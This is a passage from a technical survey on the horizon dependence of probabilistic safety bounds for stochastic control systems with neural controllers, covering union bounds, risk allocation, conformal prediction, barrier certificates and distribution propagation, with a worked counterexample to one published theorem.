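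For contracting systems, the union bound improves on the more sophisticated method. In discrete time, Liu and colleagues find that the best block length is one step for L = 0.99, which gives the plain union bound, and 19 steps for L = 0.9999.

The narrower tubes also make some control problems solvable. In a chain of three masses joined by springs and dampers, a predictive controller with an older variance-based tube found no feasible plan for any δ below 0.04. With the new tube it worked at δ = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated runs were safe. In *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) extend the method to systems whose contraction rate changes over time. For a model aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, with δ = 0.0001 over 2.5 s, the tube's largest radius in position was 0.54, versus more than 10 with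 the standard method. They estimated the contraction rate by sampling, which again leaves a gap in the proof.

### Dividing a risk budget

A verifier that knows the state's distribution can add up the q_k, but a designer who has to fix the margins in advance must divide δ among the steps. Equal shares suit the running example, where every step after the first few carries the same risk, but they waste part of δ when the risk is concentrated in certain steps.

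Suppose a drone flies for 100 steps and is close to a wall in only five of them. If the failure budget δ = 1% is split equally, each step gets 0.01%, and the 95 steps away from the wall leave almost all of their share unused. Giving nearly the whole budget to the five steps near the wall, about 0.2% each, reduces the margin they need from 3.89 to 3.09 standard deviations. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces this idea, called risk allocation, to work by Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams in 2008, and compares it to dividing a scarce resource.

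*Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) describes an iterative algorithm that finds good shares. The planner solves the control problem with fixed shares and checks which safety constraints limit the solution. It then moves risk from the steps with room to spare to the others, and repeats until the objective stops improving. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal and optimised shares for a total budget of 0.03. With equal shares, the true failure probability was far below 0.03, so the controller was more cautious than necessary. With optimised shares, the failure probability was very close to 0.03.

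Optimising the shares does not stop the union bound from counting long excursions more than once. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), a paper on operating power grids, points out that Boole's inequality stays conservative even with the best shares because it ignores the probability that several constraints fail together.

Equal shares also require a known T. If the system has no planned end, the designer can give step k a share of 6δ/(π²k²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, the shares add up to δ over all future steps. But they shrink quickly, so the margin has to grow. In the running example with δ = 1%, R must be 1.44 at step 100, 1.89 at step 10,000 and 2.25 at step 1,000,000. The guarantee holds for all time only because the permitted region keeps widening. For the fixed safe set |x| ≤ 1, the risk at step 4 already exceeds that step's share.

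### When the bound comes from data

The split also affects methods that learn their margins from recorded runs, such as conformal prediction, which is popular because it makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. It computes an error for each of M calibration runs, such as the distance between the predicted and actual state, and uses a high quantile of these errors as the margin for a new run. To keep the margin's failure probability at or below e, it uses the kth smallest error, where k is (M + 1)(1 − e) rounded up. If k exceeds M, the margin is infinite, so a finite margin requires at least 1/e − 1 calibration runs.

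If each step has its own margin and a share of δ/T, the requirement becomes M ≥ T/δ − 1. For δ = 1%, that means 9,999 complete runs at T = 100 and 999,999 at T = 10,000. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the split by giving each run a single score,

R = max(α_1R_1, ..., α_TR_T),

where R_t is the error at step t and α_t is a weight. One quantile C of this score then covers all steps at once, with a margin of C/α_t at step t. The minimum number of calibration runs for δ = 1% is 99, whatever the horizon.

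Prediction errors usually grow over time, so with equal weights the large late errors would determine C and make the early margins needlessly wide. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights by optimisation on a separate set of runs, since reusing the calibration runs would invalidate the guarantee. In tests on predictors of pedestrian paths and of an F-16's altitude, their regions were much smaller than those from the δ/T split.

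The guarantee is weaker than a sound bound in the earlier sense because it averages over the random choice of calibration runs and applies to new runs from the same distribution rather than to the worst starting state. The margins still widen with T, because the largest of many errors tends to be larger than the largest of a few. In the running example, the union bound is already so tight that a single score would barely narrow the margin, and almost all of the gain would come from needing fewer runs.

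Methods that learn a one-step guarantee from samples must also limit the chance that the sample was misleading. Mestres and colleagues split the total allowed chance equally over the steps. In their corridor simulation, each step had 99% confidence, so the 20-step guarantee had only 80%. One of their methods needed 113 noise samples at these settings. By the same formula, 99% safety over 20 steps with 99% overall confidence would take about 34,000 samples.

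## How does a barrier certificate's bound depend on the horizon?

The union bound requires the distribution of the state at every step, and for most neural controllers no formula for it exists, because every step passes the distribution through a nonlinear function. A stochastic barrier certificate avoids this problem by using a function B that gives each state a score, low where the system starts and at least 1 where it is unsafe. The verifier only has to show that the expected score rises slowly from one step to the next. As Mathiesen and colleagues point out, these conditions are static, so they can be checked without following the system through time. The horizon appears only in the final bound, where it multiplies the limit on how much the expected score can rise per step.

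### From a barrier to a bound

A certificate consists of the function B and two numbers, the initial level η and the drift constant β, such that

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x,
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state,
- B(x) ≤ η for every initial state,
- E[B(x')] ≤ B(x) + β for every safe state,

where E is the expected value over the noise in the next step. If β is zero, the scores along a run form a supermartingale: their expected next value is never above the present one. With a positive β, many papers call the process a c-martingale, where c is the permitted rise.

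Deriving a bound from these conditions uses the stopped process, which freezes each run at its first unsafe state. A run that has failed at any time up to T is still unsafe at step T in the stopped process, so the probability that the original process fails *by* step T equals the probability that the stopped process is unsafe *at* step T.

The expected score of the stopped process starts at η or below. At each step it rises by at most β, since runs that are still moving obey the fourth condition and frozen runs don't change. After T steps it is therefore at most η + βT. Every failed run has a score of at least 1 and no run has a negative score, so the fraction of failed runs cannot exceed the average score. Hence

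failure probability ≤ η + βT.

*Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* traces the underlying lemma to Harold Kushner's 1967 book on stochastic stability and notes that Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake used it in 2012. When β is zero, the bound does not depend on the horizon T and holds for all time. However, in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) cite Kushner for the fact that β cannot be zero when the set is bounded and the noise never vanishes.

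The proof charges β for all T steps, although a frozen run no longer rises. Kim, Back and colleagues (2026), in *Making Task Abstractions Executable*, write out the sharper version before they round it up. If N is the number of steps before a run freezes or reaches T, then

failure probability ≤ η + β E[N].

Their application shows how conservative the method can be. They certify that a simulated robot stays close enough to its planned path to pass through a door or reach a target, over 120 steps of 0.05 s. The score is a quadratic function of the tracking error, so the certified error grows as √(T/δ), where δ is the permitted risk. At δ = 0.5 the certified position error is 4.21 cm, just inside the 4.3 cm tolerance, but at δ = 0.2 it is 6.66 cm and the certificate fails. Yet all 300 simulated runs succeeded with each of the two repair methods they tested.

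### One worst-case rise, charged at every step

For the running example, B = x² is the obvious first choice. The expected next score is 0.25x² + 0.0625, so the expected change is 0.0625 − 0.75x². This is largest at x = 0, which gives β = 0.0625. The system starts at 0, so η is 0 and the bound is 0.0625T. The bound reaches 1 at T = 16 and becomes vacuous, although the true failure probability at that horizon is below 1%.

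The expected score levels off at 0.083, the long-run variance of the state, instead of rising by 0.0625 at every step, because the score tends to fall once |x| exceeds 0.29. The certificate's bound does not reflect these falls because it adds the largest expected rise over all safe states at every step, regardless of where the system is likely to be.

Flatter barriers lower β. With B = x⁴, noise near the centre hardly changes B, and β drops to 0.0141. The following table shows how far flattening the barrier can reduce β. The barriers in the last two rows are not polynomials. The one after x¹⁰ is the simplest possible barrier, equal to 0 on safe states and 1 on unsafe ones.

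| Barrier | β | Where the worst rise occurs | Bound reaches 1 at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.0625 | 0 | T = 16 |
| x⁴ | 0.0141 | ±0.22 | T = 71 |
| x⁶ | 0.0083 | ±0.38 | T = 121 |
| x⁸ | 0.0078 | ±0.49 | T = 129 |
| x¹⁰ | 0.0097 | ±0.58 | T = 103 |
| 0 if safe, 1 if unsafe | 0.0228 | ±1 | T = 44 |
| Best possible | 0.00051 | the same everywhere | T = 1,950 |

As the power increases, the worst rise moves outwards to states that the system visits less often. For powers above 8, the barrier is so steep near and past the edge that β grows again. The 0-or-1 barrier has its worst rise at the edge, where the system almost never is, and this barrier's bound is the sum εT from the previous section.

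The best barrier spreads the rise evenly. Let m(x) be the mean number of steps to failure from x, with m = 0 at unsafe states. One step uses up one unit of the remaining time, so E[m(x')] = m(x) − 1 at every safe state. The function

B(x) = 1 − m(x)/m(0)

therefore has an expected rise of exactly 1/m(0) at every safe state. It is never negative, because the centre is the safest place to start. Since m(0) is about 1,950, the bound is T/1,950.

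Until the bound becomes vacuous, no certificate with these four conditions can give a bound below T/m(0). As T grows in the sharper inequality from Kim and colleagues' proof, the failure probability tends to 1 and E[N] tends to m(0), so 1 ≤ η + βm(0). Reducing β below 1/m(0) therefore requires an η large enough to keep the bound at or above T/m(0).

The best barrier follows the straight line λT almost exactly and lasts slightly longer than the union bound, which lasts 1,880 steps. The polynomial barriers give worse bounds because their slopes are too steep, by a factor of 15 for x⁸ and more than 120 for x². But finding m is as hard as the original problem. The best barrier also jumps from about 0.03 just inside the edge to 1, which no polynomial or continuous network can do.

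### Certificates made for one horizon

The four conditions do not contain T, so a single certificate gives a bound for every horizon. But the best certificate depends on T, because a small β matters more than a small η when the horizon is long.

Suppose the running example may start anywhere in |x| ≤ 0.9. Then x¹⁰ has a lower initial level than x⁸ (0.35 versus 0.43) but a larger β. At T = 10, the bound is 45% with x¹⁰ and 51% with x⁸. x⁸ gives the lower bound from T = 43 onward, and at T = 60 the bound is 93% with x¹⁰ and 90% with x⁸.

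Mathiesen and colleagues represent B as a neural network and include this trade-off in its training loss, which combines η + βT, estimated on sampled states, with penalties for violating the other conditions. A network trained for T = 10 would still be a valid certificate at T = 1,000, but its β may be too large to give a useful bound there, because the training loss multiplied β by only 10.

Another approach is to search for polynomial barriers by sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. In *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) minimise η + β for every horizon. They call this a heuristic chosen to keep the optimisation simple. It is equivalent to minimising the linear bound for T = 1.

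Loose bounds in the verifier also increase β, which the horizon then multiplies. Mathiesen and colleagues compute β by dividing the state space into regions, subtracting a lower bound on B(x) from an upper bound on E[B(x')] in each region, and taking the largest result. Suppose a verifier of the running example has an exact model of the closed loop but uses constant bounds on regions of width 0.1. The useful horizon shrinks from 16 steps to 15 for x², but from 129 to 67 for x⁸, because x⁸ changes a lot within a region near the edge. The barrier shapes that give long horizons with exact bounds therefore also require the finest partitions.

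### Barriers that contract

The linear condition permits the same rise everywhere, even though a good controller pulls high scores down. A contracting condition takes this into account:

E[B(x')] ≤ B(x)/α + β for every safe state, with α above 1.

Santoyo and colleagues take the resulting bounds from Kushner's book, where they come in separate cases. If αβ ≤ α − 1, then

safety probability ≥ (1 − η)(1 − β)^T.

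The proof is short. The inequality αβ ≤ α − 1 means that 1/α ≤ 1 − β, so E[B(x')] ≤ (1 − β)B(x) + β. Rearranged, this is

E[1 − B(x')] ≥ (1 − β)(1 − B(x)).

Let the margin at x be 1 − B(x). From any safe state, the expected margin after one step is at least 1 − β times the current margin. Let s_k(x) be the probability of staying safe for k steps from x. Then s_0(x) is at least the margin, because it is 1 at safe states, where the margin is at most 1, and 0 at unsafe states, where the margin is at most 0. Each further step multiplies this lower bound by 1 − β, so s_T(x) ≥ (1 − β)^T (1 − B(x)).

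For B = x² in the running example, α is 4 and β is 1/16. The bound on the failure probability at T = 16 is 1 − (15/16)^16, or 0.64, instead of 1. This bound never reaches 1. As with the product bound, however, most of the improvement comes at horizons where the bound is already too large to be useful.

| T | True failure probability | x², linear | x², contracting | x⁸, linear | x⁸, contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
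| 10 | 0.44% | 63% | 48% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 625% | 99.8% | 78% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 6,250% | over 99.9% | 778% | over 99.9% |

Here too, the shape of B matters more than the form of the bound, but with an ideal barrier the contracting form can follow the true failure probability at every horizon. This barrier comes from the quasi-stationary theory, and its margin at x is the long-run chance of survival from x relative to that from the centre. Each step multiplies the expected margin by exactly 1 − h, where h is the long-run hazard of about 0.051%, so the bound on the failure probability is 1 − (1 − h)^T. At T = 1,000 the bound is 40%, which is the true value.

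Work on control barrier functions states the same bound using a function h(x) that is non-negative on the safe set and never larger than some M. The controller ensures E[h(x')] ≥ g·h(x) for some g below 1. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* gives the failure bound as 1 − g^T h(x_0)/M. Substituting B = 1 − h/M and β = 1 − g turns it into the contracting form. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) extends this type of bound to every larger set h(x) ≥ −γ, so a designer can see how quickly the risk falls if small violations are acceptable.

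Kushner's other case covers αβ > α − 1. The bound is then

failure probability ≤ η α^(−T) + (1 − α^(−T)) αβ/(α − 1).

As T grows, the right-hand side tends to αβ/(α − 1), which is above 1 in this case, so the bound eventually becomes vacuous. It can still stay below 1 for longer than the linear bound. For example, the slow loop x' = 0.99x + v, with a noise standard deviation of 0.15 and the usual safe set, has a long-run spread wider than the safe set. With B = x² and a start at x = 0, the linear bound stays below 1 for 44 steps and Kushner's for 107. Santoyo and colleagues found the same ranking in continuous-time tests on a system with a similar pull towards zero. Their contracting polynomial bound stayed informative at noise levels where an earlier bound with constant drift had reached 1.

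### At step T or by step T?

Kushner's second bound is false without the condition αβ > α − 1, which is easy to overlook. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains neural barriers for four standard control tasks with noisy sensors. Its Theorem 4 is the linear bound η + βT, with a general threshold in place of 1. The theorem also requires the drift condition at unsafe states, though using the stopped process makes this requirement unnecessary. Theorem 5 is Kushner's second formula, but the version in the conference paper's technical report allows any positive α and has no side condition.

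In the running example, the floor means that no controller can keep the safety probability above 53% over 10,000 steps. This rules out the bound from Theorem 5. With B = x², α = 4 and β = 1/16, the quantity αβ/(α − 1) is 1/12, so the theorem would give a safety probability of at least 91.7% for every T.

The running example needs a small change to become a counterexample, because Zhi and colleagues assume a closed and bounded state space. Suppose the controller outputs u = 0.5z, where z is the measured state, the next state is u, and the sensor error is uniform between −1.2 and 1.2. The closed loop is then x' = 0.5x + v, with v uniform between −0.6 and 0.6, and a run that starts at 0 stays between −1.2 and 1.2. With B = x², α is 4 and β is 0.12, so Theorem 5 gives a safety probability of at least 0.84 for all time. But from any safe state at or above zero, four consecutive values of v above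 0.55 take the state past 1. By symmetry, four values below −0.55 take any negative safe state past −1. Such a sequence has a fixed positive probability, so a run eventually fails with probability 1.

The error is in the appendix proof. Zhi and colleagues freeze each run when it becomes unsafe, as in the proof of the linear bound, and then apply the contracting condition at every step, including after the freeze. A run frozen at score 1 keeps that score, but the condition requires its next score to be at most 1/α + β. For α above 1, a score of 1 meets that limit only if αβ ≥ α − 1. When that inequality holds, capping B at 1 repairs the proof, and the result is Kushner's second case.

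In the running example, the contracting inequality holds at all states, safe or unsafe, so the expected score of the original, unfrozen process never exceeds 1/12. The system therefore has at most an 8.3% chance of being unsafe *at* any particular step. This figure does not bound the probability of failing *by* step T, because a run that left the safe set and returned has a low score again.

Simulation would not easily reveal the mistake. In the running example, the true safety probability stays above 0.917 until about T = 170, so the false bound looks valid and even cautious at shorter horizons. Zhi and colleagues report that their bounds enclosed the simulated values in all four tasks, but agreement over the simulated horizons does not make up for the missing condition. Their Theorem 6 gives a linear *upper* bound on the safety probability, and its proof also applies a drift condition to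 frozen runs. When the drift constant is positive, this bound falls below zero at long horizons, which is impossible for a valid upper bound on a probability.

### One barrier per step

A single function has to serve all T steps, which is why it needs a worst-case charge. With a separate function B_k for each step k from 0 to T, the charge can disappear. Each B_k must be non-negative and at least 1 on unsafe states, and for every safe x

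E[B_{k+1}(x')] ≤ B_k(x).

The score of the stopped process is now a supermartingale, and the failure probability from x_0 is at most B_0(x_0).

The best choice for B_k(x) is the true probability of failing in the remaining T − k steps, starting from state x. Dynamic programming computes it backwards from B_T, which is 0 on safe states and 1 on unsafe ones. For each earlier step k, B_k(x) is 1 if x is unsafe and otherwise the expected value of B_{k+1} at the next state. This gives the exact failure probability at every horizon.

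The other bounds are special cases in which the functions for different steps all have a prescribed form:

| Bound | Function for step k |
|---|---|
| Linear | B(x) + β(T − k) |
| Contracting | 1 − (1 − β)^(T−k) (1 − B(x)) |
| Union bound | expected number of unsafe steps from k to T, starting at x |
| Dynamic programming | probability of failing between k and T, starting at x |

In the linear case, the function moves down by β at each step. The union bound was much tighter than the polynomial barriers because its function depends on where the system is likely to go from x. The union bound differs from dynamic programming only in that it counts a run again each time the run is unsafe.

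With a time-varying barrier, a guarantee over 1,000 steps requires 1,000 functions, each with its own proof, or one function that takes the step number as an additional input. If the verifier can only prove that E[B_{k+1}(x')] exceeds B_k(x) by at most e, the bound increases by Te over T steps, so an error of 0.0001 per step adds ten percentage points over 1,000 steps. A more precise computation can reduce e, whereas the β of a fixed polynomial has a minimum that more computation cannot lower.

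A designer can also use a few functions, for instance one for each phase of a flight. The drone from the previous section is near a wall in only five of its 100 steps, so the high per-step amount would then be added to its bound five times instead of 100.

### Using more than the average

All the barrier bounds so far use only the expected change in the score, so they are the same whether the score moves in tiny steps or in rare large jumps. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* also uses the size of the jumps, through Freedman's inequality, a 1975 result that limits how far a supermartingale can stray.

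The method works with a function h that is non-negative on the safe set. It needs a number δ such that h never falls more than δ below its expected next value, and an upper bound σ² on the variance of h in one step. Let r be the margin that remains after the drift: h(x_0) − cT if the expected value of h falls by at most c per step, or g^T h(x_0) under the contracting condition. With A = r/δ and V = σ²T/δ²,

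failure probability ≤ (V/(A + V))^(A+V) · e^A.

Suppose a vehicle is 1 m from a wall and moves by x' = x + v, where v is uniform between −0.1 m and 0.1 m. Let h be the distance x, so the drift is zero, δ is 0.1 and σ² is 0.0033. The bound is 1.2% at T = 25, 25% at T = 100 and 69% at T = 400, while the true values are about 7% at T = 100 and about 37% at T = 400. The bound is loose, but it starts very low and then grows nonlinearly, because random disturbances partly cancel and the typical distance covered grows only as √T. The ordinary barrier bounds do not apply here because they require h to have an upper limit, and the distance to a wall has none.

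Freedman's inequality does not remove the effect of drift. In the running example with h = 1 − x², c is 0.0625, so drift uses up the margin r at T = 16, exactly when the linear bound becomes vacuous. Applying the inequality would also require truncating the normal noise, because its jumps are unbounded. The contracting version has a similar weakness, because g^T tends to zero however small the noise is.

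*Bounding Stochastic Safety* proves that the new bound is at least as good as the older one when rδ ≥ σ²T and r is below M by at least about 2.6δ. The first condition is easier to meet at short horizons, since σ²T grows with T while r can only shrink. For the vehicle, it holds up to T = 30. The paper's main test uses a simplified walking robot that takes three steps per second and has to avoid a round obstacle, where h is the distance to the obstacle. Across 5,000 simulated trials per setting, the bound on risk rose gradually with the size of the disturbance, whereas a worst-case analysis gives only the earliest possible time of a collision.

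Two recent papers relax or remove the upper limit on the function in other ways. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) restates the linear bound and relaxes the limit with auxiliary functions. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) removes the limit in discrete-time conditions that bound the safety probability from above. These conditions do not tighten η + βT, but they give a lower bound on the failure probability, which limits how much η + βT can overestimate it.

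The idea is to reverse the drift condition. Suppose a function w never exceeds M, and its expected value rises by *at least* β from every safe state. A run that stays safe for a long time would push w above its limit, so long survival must be rare:

probability of staying safe up to step T ≤ (M − w(x_0)) / (β(T + 1)).

Xue and colleagues review an earlier condition of this form. Its limit M excludes polynomials when the state space is unbounded. Their new conditions allow polynomials, so standard optimisation software can search for a suitable function. In the running example, w = −m(x) has M = 0 and β = 1, and the safety probability over 10,000 steps is at most 1,950/10,001, or 19.5%. The floor gave a weaker bound of 53%, and the true value is 0.6%.

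## What happens when the distribution of the state is propagated step by step?

In the running example, the union bound was much tighter than the polynomial barriers, but it requires the distribution of the state at every step. That distribution is easy to track there, because halving a normal variable and adding normal noise gives another normal variable.

This only works because the controller's two neurons have matching slopes, which makes the closed loop linear. Suppose the second neuron is missing, so that u = −0.5 ReLU(x). The closed loop then halves positive states and leaves negative ones unchanged before noise is added. After one step from 0, the state is normal with a standard deviation of 0.25. Applying the closed loop again, before adding noise, gives a distribution with half its probability on each side of zero but a mean of −0.05. The mean and median of a normal distribution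 are equal, so this distribution is not normal, and adding normal noise cannot make it normal again. A larger network distorts the distribution in many places at every step.

### How the components multiply

The usual remedy is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions called components. Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification*, build the mixture for the next step as follows:

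1. Divide the state space into cells and choose a representative point in each.
2. Compute the probability of each cell under the present mixture.
3. Move all of a cell's probability to its representative point and apply the closed loop to that point.
4. Add the noise, which turns each point back into a normal distribution.

The new mixture has one component per cell, weighted by the cell's probability. Unlike a single normal distribution with the correct mean and variance, it can represent states that fall into two clusters, as when some runs pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right.

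If a method splits each component separately, the number of components grows exponentially. With four pieces per component, one component becomes 4^10 = 1,048,576 after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty. The 2024 scheme avoids this by using the same cells for all components, so the number of cells at one step is the number of components at the next. It must still compute how much of each component lies in each cell, and this work grows with the square of the mixture size. The largest mixture in the paper has 127,220 components. Dividing it into as many cells would take about 16 billion such calculations for a single step.

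Pruning and merging limit the number of components in a mixture. Pruning drops components with low weights. If the dropped weights add up to w, the probability of any event changes by at most w, and a sound verifier counts w as failure probability. Merging replaces several components with one. If two normal components have standard deviation 0.25 and centres 0.1 apart, moving both centres to the midpoint changes the probability of any event by at most 8% of the pair's combined weight and moves their mass by 0.05.

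Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, compress the mixture to a fixed size. Before the noise is added, their approximation is a finite set of weighted points. They group these points into N clusters and replace each cluster with one point. They then compute the exact distance between the original and reduced sets by linear programming and include it in the error bound. *discretize_distributions* (2025), a Python tool, converts a Gaussian mixture to a finite set of points, with a certified bound on the same kind of distance.

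### Errors that add

The 8% error in the merging example is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This measure suits safety proofs because it bounds the error in the probability of any event, including being outside the safe set. If the mixture has 2% of its probability outside the safe set and its total variation distance from the true distribution is at most 1%, the true probability of being outside is at most 3%.

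A step of the system never enlarges this distance. If the distance is d, one can pair true runs with approximate runs so that a share 1 − d of the pairs have identical states. Give both members of each pair the same noise, and identical states stay identical. The distance after the step is therefore still at most d, and the new approximation adds an error e_k of its own:

d_{k+1} ≤ d_k + e_k.

Figueiredo and colleagues compute e_k by multiplying each cell's probability by the largest error that moving a state to the cell's representative point can cause, then summing over the cells. In one dimension with normal noise of standard deviation σ, if the closed loop maps two states to points a distance a apart, replacing one state with the other causes an error of 2Φ(a/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

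For the running example with cells of width 0.1, a is at most 0.025 and the error is 4% per step. The first step is exact because the starting state is known. The errors then add up, so the bound passes 100% after about 26 steps, when the true failure probability is 1.3%.

Nearly all of this error comes from loose steps in the proof. Rounding each state to the middle of its cell and then halving it acts like extra noise with a variance of about 0.0002, a third of one per cent of the real noise variance. The additive law also does not account for noise erasing old errors. From any two safe states, the distributions of the next state overlap by at least 4.5%, so part of any error within the safe set disappears at each step.

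The 2024 paper tests four systems, none with a neural controller. The Dubins car is a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers. Figueiredo and colleagues concentrate their cells where the error is largest and compare the result with what the same number of evenly spaced cells gives.

| System | T | Error bound after one step | Error bound after T steps | With evenly spaced cells, after T steps |
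|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two starting clusters | 10 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| Unstable polynomial | 7 | 0.004 | 0.099 | 0.179 |
| Linear, uniform noise | 5 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Dubins car | 5 | 0.028 | 0.198 | 1.00 |

At its average rate over five steps, the bound for the Dubins car would become vacuous around step 25.

Adding components reduces the error slowly. For one step of the two-dimensional polynomial system with a noise variance of 0.001, 127 components gave an error bound of 0.471. Each refinement cut most cells into four and roughly halved the error, so reaching 0.020 took 127,220 components. If the time horizon T doubles, the error per step must halve to keep the total error fixed. In two dimensions, this requires four times as many components and 16 times as much work per step, while in three dimensions it requires 64 times as much work per step.

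Stronger noise makes failure more likely but makes the bound easier to prove. With a variance of 1 instead of 0.001, the polynomial system needed only 121 components for the same bound of 0.020. When the noise is stronger, a state and its representative point have more similar next-state distributions, so replacing one with the other adds less error. In the running example, halving σ makes failure far less likely but doubles the error that the proof adds at each step.

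### Errors that multiply

The distance of 0.05 in the merging example is an error of a different kind. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance by which probability mass must move to turn one into the other. Let θ_k be this distance at step k, and pair the runs so that the states in a pair are θ_k apart on average. Both members again receive the same noise. If the closed loop has Lipschitz constant L, the average distance after the step is at most Lθ_k. A new approximation error ε comes on top:

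θ_{k+1} ≤ Lθ_k + ε.

Starting from zero error, the terms form a geometric series, so for L other than 1

θ_T ≤ ε(1 + L + ... + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

The table below uses ε = 0.01. The middle column, where L = 1, also applies to total variation with an error of 0.01 per step.

| T | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 455 |
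| 100 | 0.050 | 1.00 | 4.1 million |

For L = 0.8, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 0.05, however long the system runs. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit of this type. Its method rounds the state before applying the closed loop, so L shrinks the new rounding error too, and the limit becomes Lε/(1 − L), or 0.04 here. The paper presents this fixed limit as a fundamental advantage over the total variation bounds from 2024, which grow linearly with time whatever the dynamics.

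The advantage depends on proving a small L. In the running example, L = 0.5 limits the error to 0.02. Multiplying the norms of the controller's layers gives L = 2, which raises the bound to 10.2 at T = 10.

The 2025 experiments run for 50 steps with 100 points per step. They use a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and then takes the square root. The three systems are a noisy neural network layer applied repeatedly, a linear model of four connected water tanks, and Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must be driven up a hill. The refined bound in the table replaces the single constant L with separate limits around each point, and uses the fact that some systems have bounded outputs.

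| System | Estimated error at T = 50 | Refined bound | Bound from L alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network layer | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.356 |
| Four tanks | 0.077 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Mountain Car | 0.068 | 3.18 | 1.1 × 10^14 |

For Mountain Car, the bound from L alone roughly doubles at every step. The refined bound levels off, but this has limited use. Apart from the noise, whose standard deviation is 0.1 in each direction, the next state always lies in a box with a diagonal of about 2.4, so an error bound of 3.18 does not narrow down where in the box the state is. The estimates from simulation show that the approximation itself is good.

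Adams and colleagues ran their tests for 20 steps and allowed the noise distribution to be uncertain by a Wasserstein distance θ_ω, which adds to the error at every step. One test system rotates the state and scales it by 0.8. Raising θ_ω from 0.001 to 0.1 increased its final error bound from 0.054 to 0.544, a rise of 0.490. The geometric series gives a rise of 0.489, which is the extra 0.099 per step multiplied by (1 − 0.8^20)/0.2.

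The same change raised the bound for a neural model of a pendulum from 0.423 to 2.488. The increase is about 21 times the extra error per step, which corresponds to an L just above 1. Adams and colleagues attribute the growing error to bound propagation, which gives loose bounds on a network. More computation had a smaller effect on the pendulum's bound. With ten components kept after compression, increasing the number of points from 10 to 1,000 lowered it only from 0.447 to 0.355.

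### From accurate distributions to the failure probability

Two distributions can be close in Wasserstein distance and still have very different probabilities of being unsafe. In the running example, a distribution with all its mass at 0.999 is certainly safe and one with all its mass at 1.001 is certainly unsafe, though the distance between them is only 0.002. A verifier can allow for this by widening the unsafe set by a margin r. The true probability of being unsafe is then at most the probability of the widened set under the approximate distribution plus θ/r, where θ is the Wasserstein error. With an error of 0.02 and a margin of 0.1, θ/r adds 20 percentage points to the bound.

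The noise makes it possible to convert Wasserstein error into total variation error more tightly. In the running example with cells of width 0.1, the Wasserstein error settles at 0.05 or less. Rounding moves the state by up to another 0.05, and the closed loop halves the total, so the centres of the next normal distributions differ by at most 0.05 on average. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, the total variation error is then at most 8% at any step, whereas the bound from the additive law reached 100% after about 26 steps.

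Even so, this error is in the probability of being unsafe at one step. Figueiredo and colleagues applied their 2024 method to the linear system with two starting clusters and bounded the probability that the state is in an obstacle at each of ten steps. The bounds were close to the simulated values at step 5 (21.5% against 18.4%), step 6 (42.1% against 38.0%) and step 7 (25.6% against 20.9%). At step 10, the simulated value was zero and the bound was 6.2%, all of it approximation error. A union bound over the ten steps gives 115%, which is vacuous. The simulated values add up to 80.8%, so the probability of ever hitting an obstacle could be anywhere between about 38% and 81%, depending on how many runs stay in one for several steps.

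Adding the per-step bounds also counts earlier errors repeatedly. If every approximation adds e, the bound at step k contains about ke, and the sum over T steps contains about eT²/2. Removing the unsafe mass at each step avoids this. The verifier computes how much of the mixture lies outside the safe set, adds this to a running total of failed probability, and propagates only the rest. The running total estimates the probability of ever failing. The additive law still holds, because the pairing argument also applies to the stopped process used for barrier certificates. For this process, "has failed by step T" is a single event, so the error in its probability is at most the sum of the e_k.

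In the running example, with 2,000 cells of width 0.001, each approximation adds 0.04 percentage points to the error bound. At T = 100, removing the unsafe mass gives a failure bound of about 9%. The error bound accounts for 4 percentage points of this, and the rest is close to the true failure probability of 4.9%. Adding up separate bounds for the 100 steps instead would include almost 200 percentage points of error.

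The Wasserstein law no longer holds once the verifier removes runs, because two runs a tiny distance apart can lie on opposite sides of the boundary, where one is removed and the other is kept. No finite L bounds this jump. A Wasserstein error that stays bounded for all time therefore does not guarantee safety for all time.

### Sets that carry probabilities

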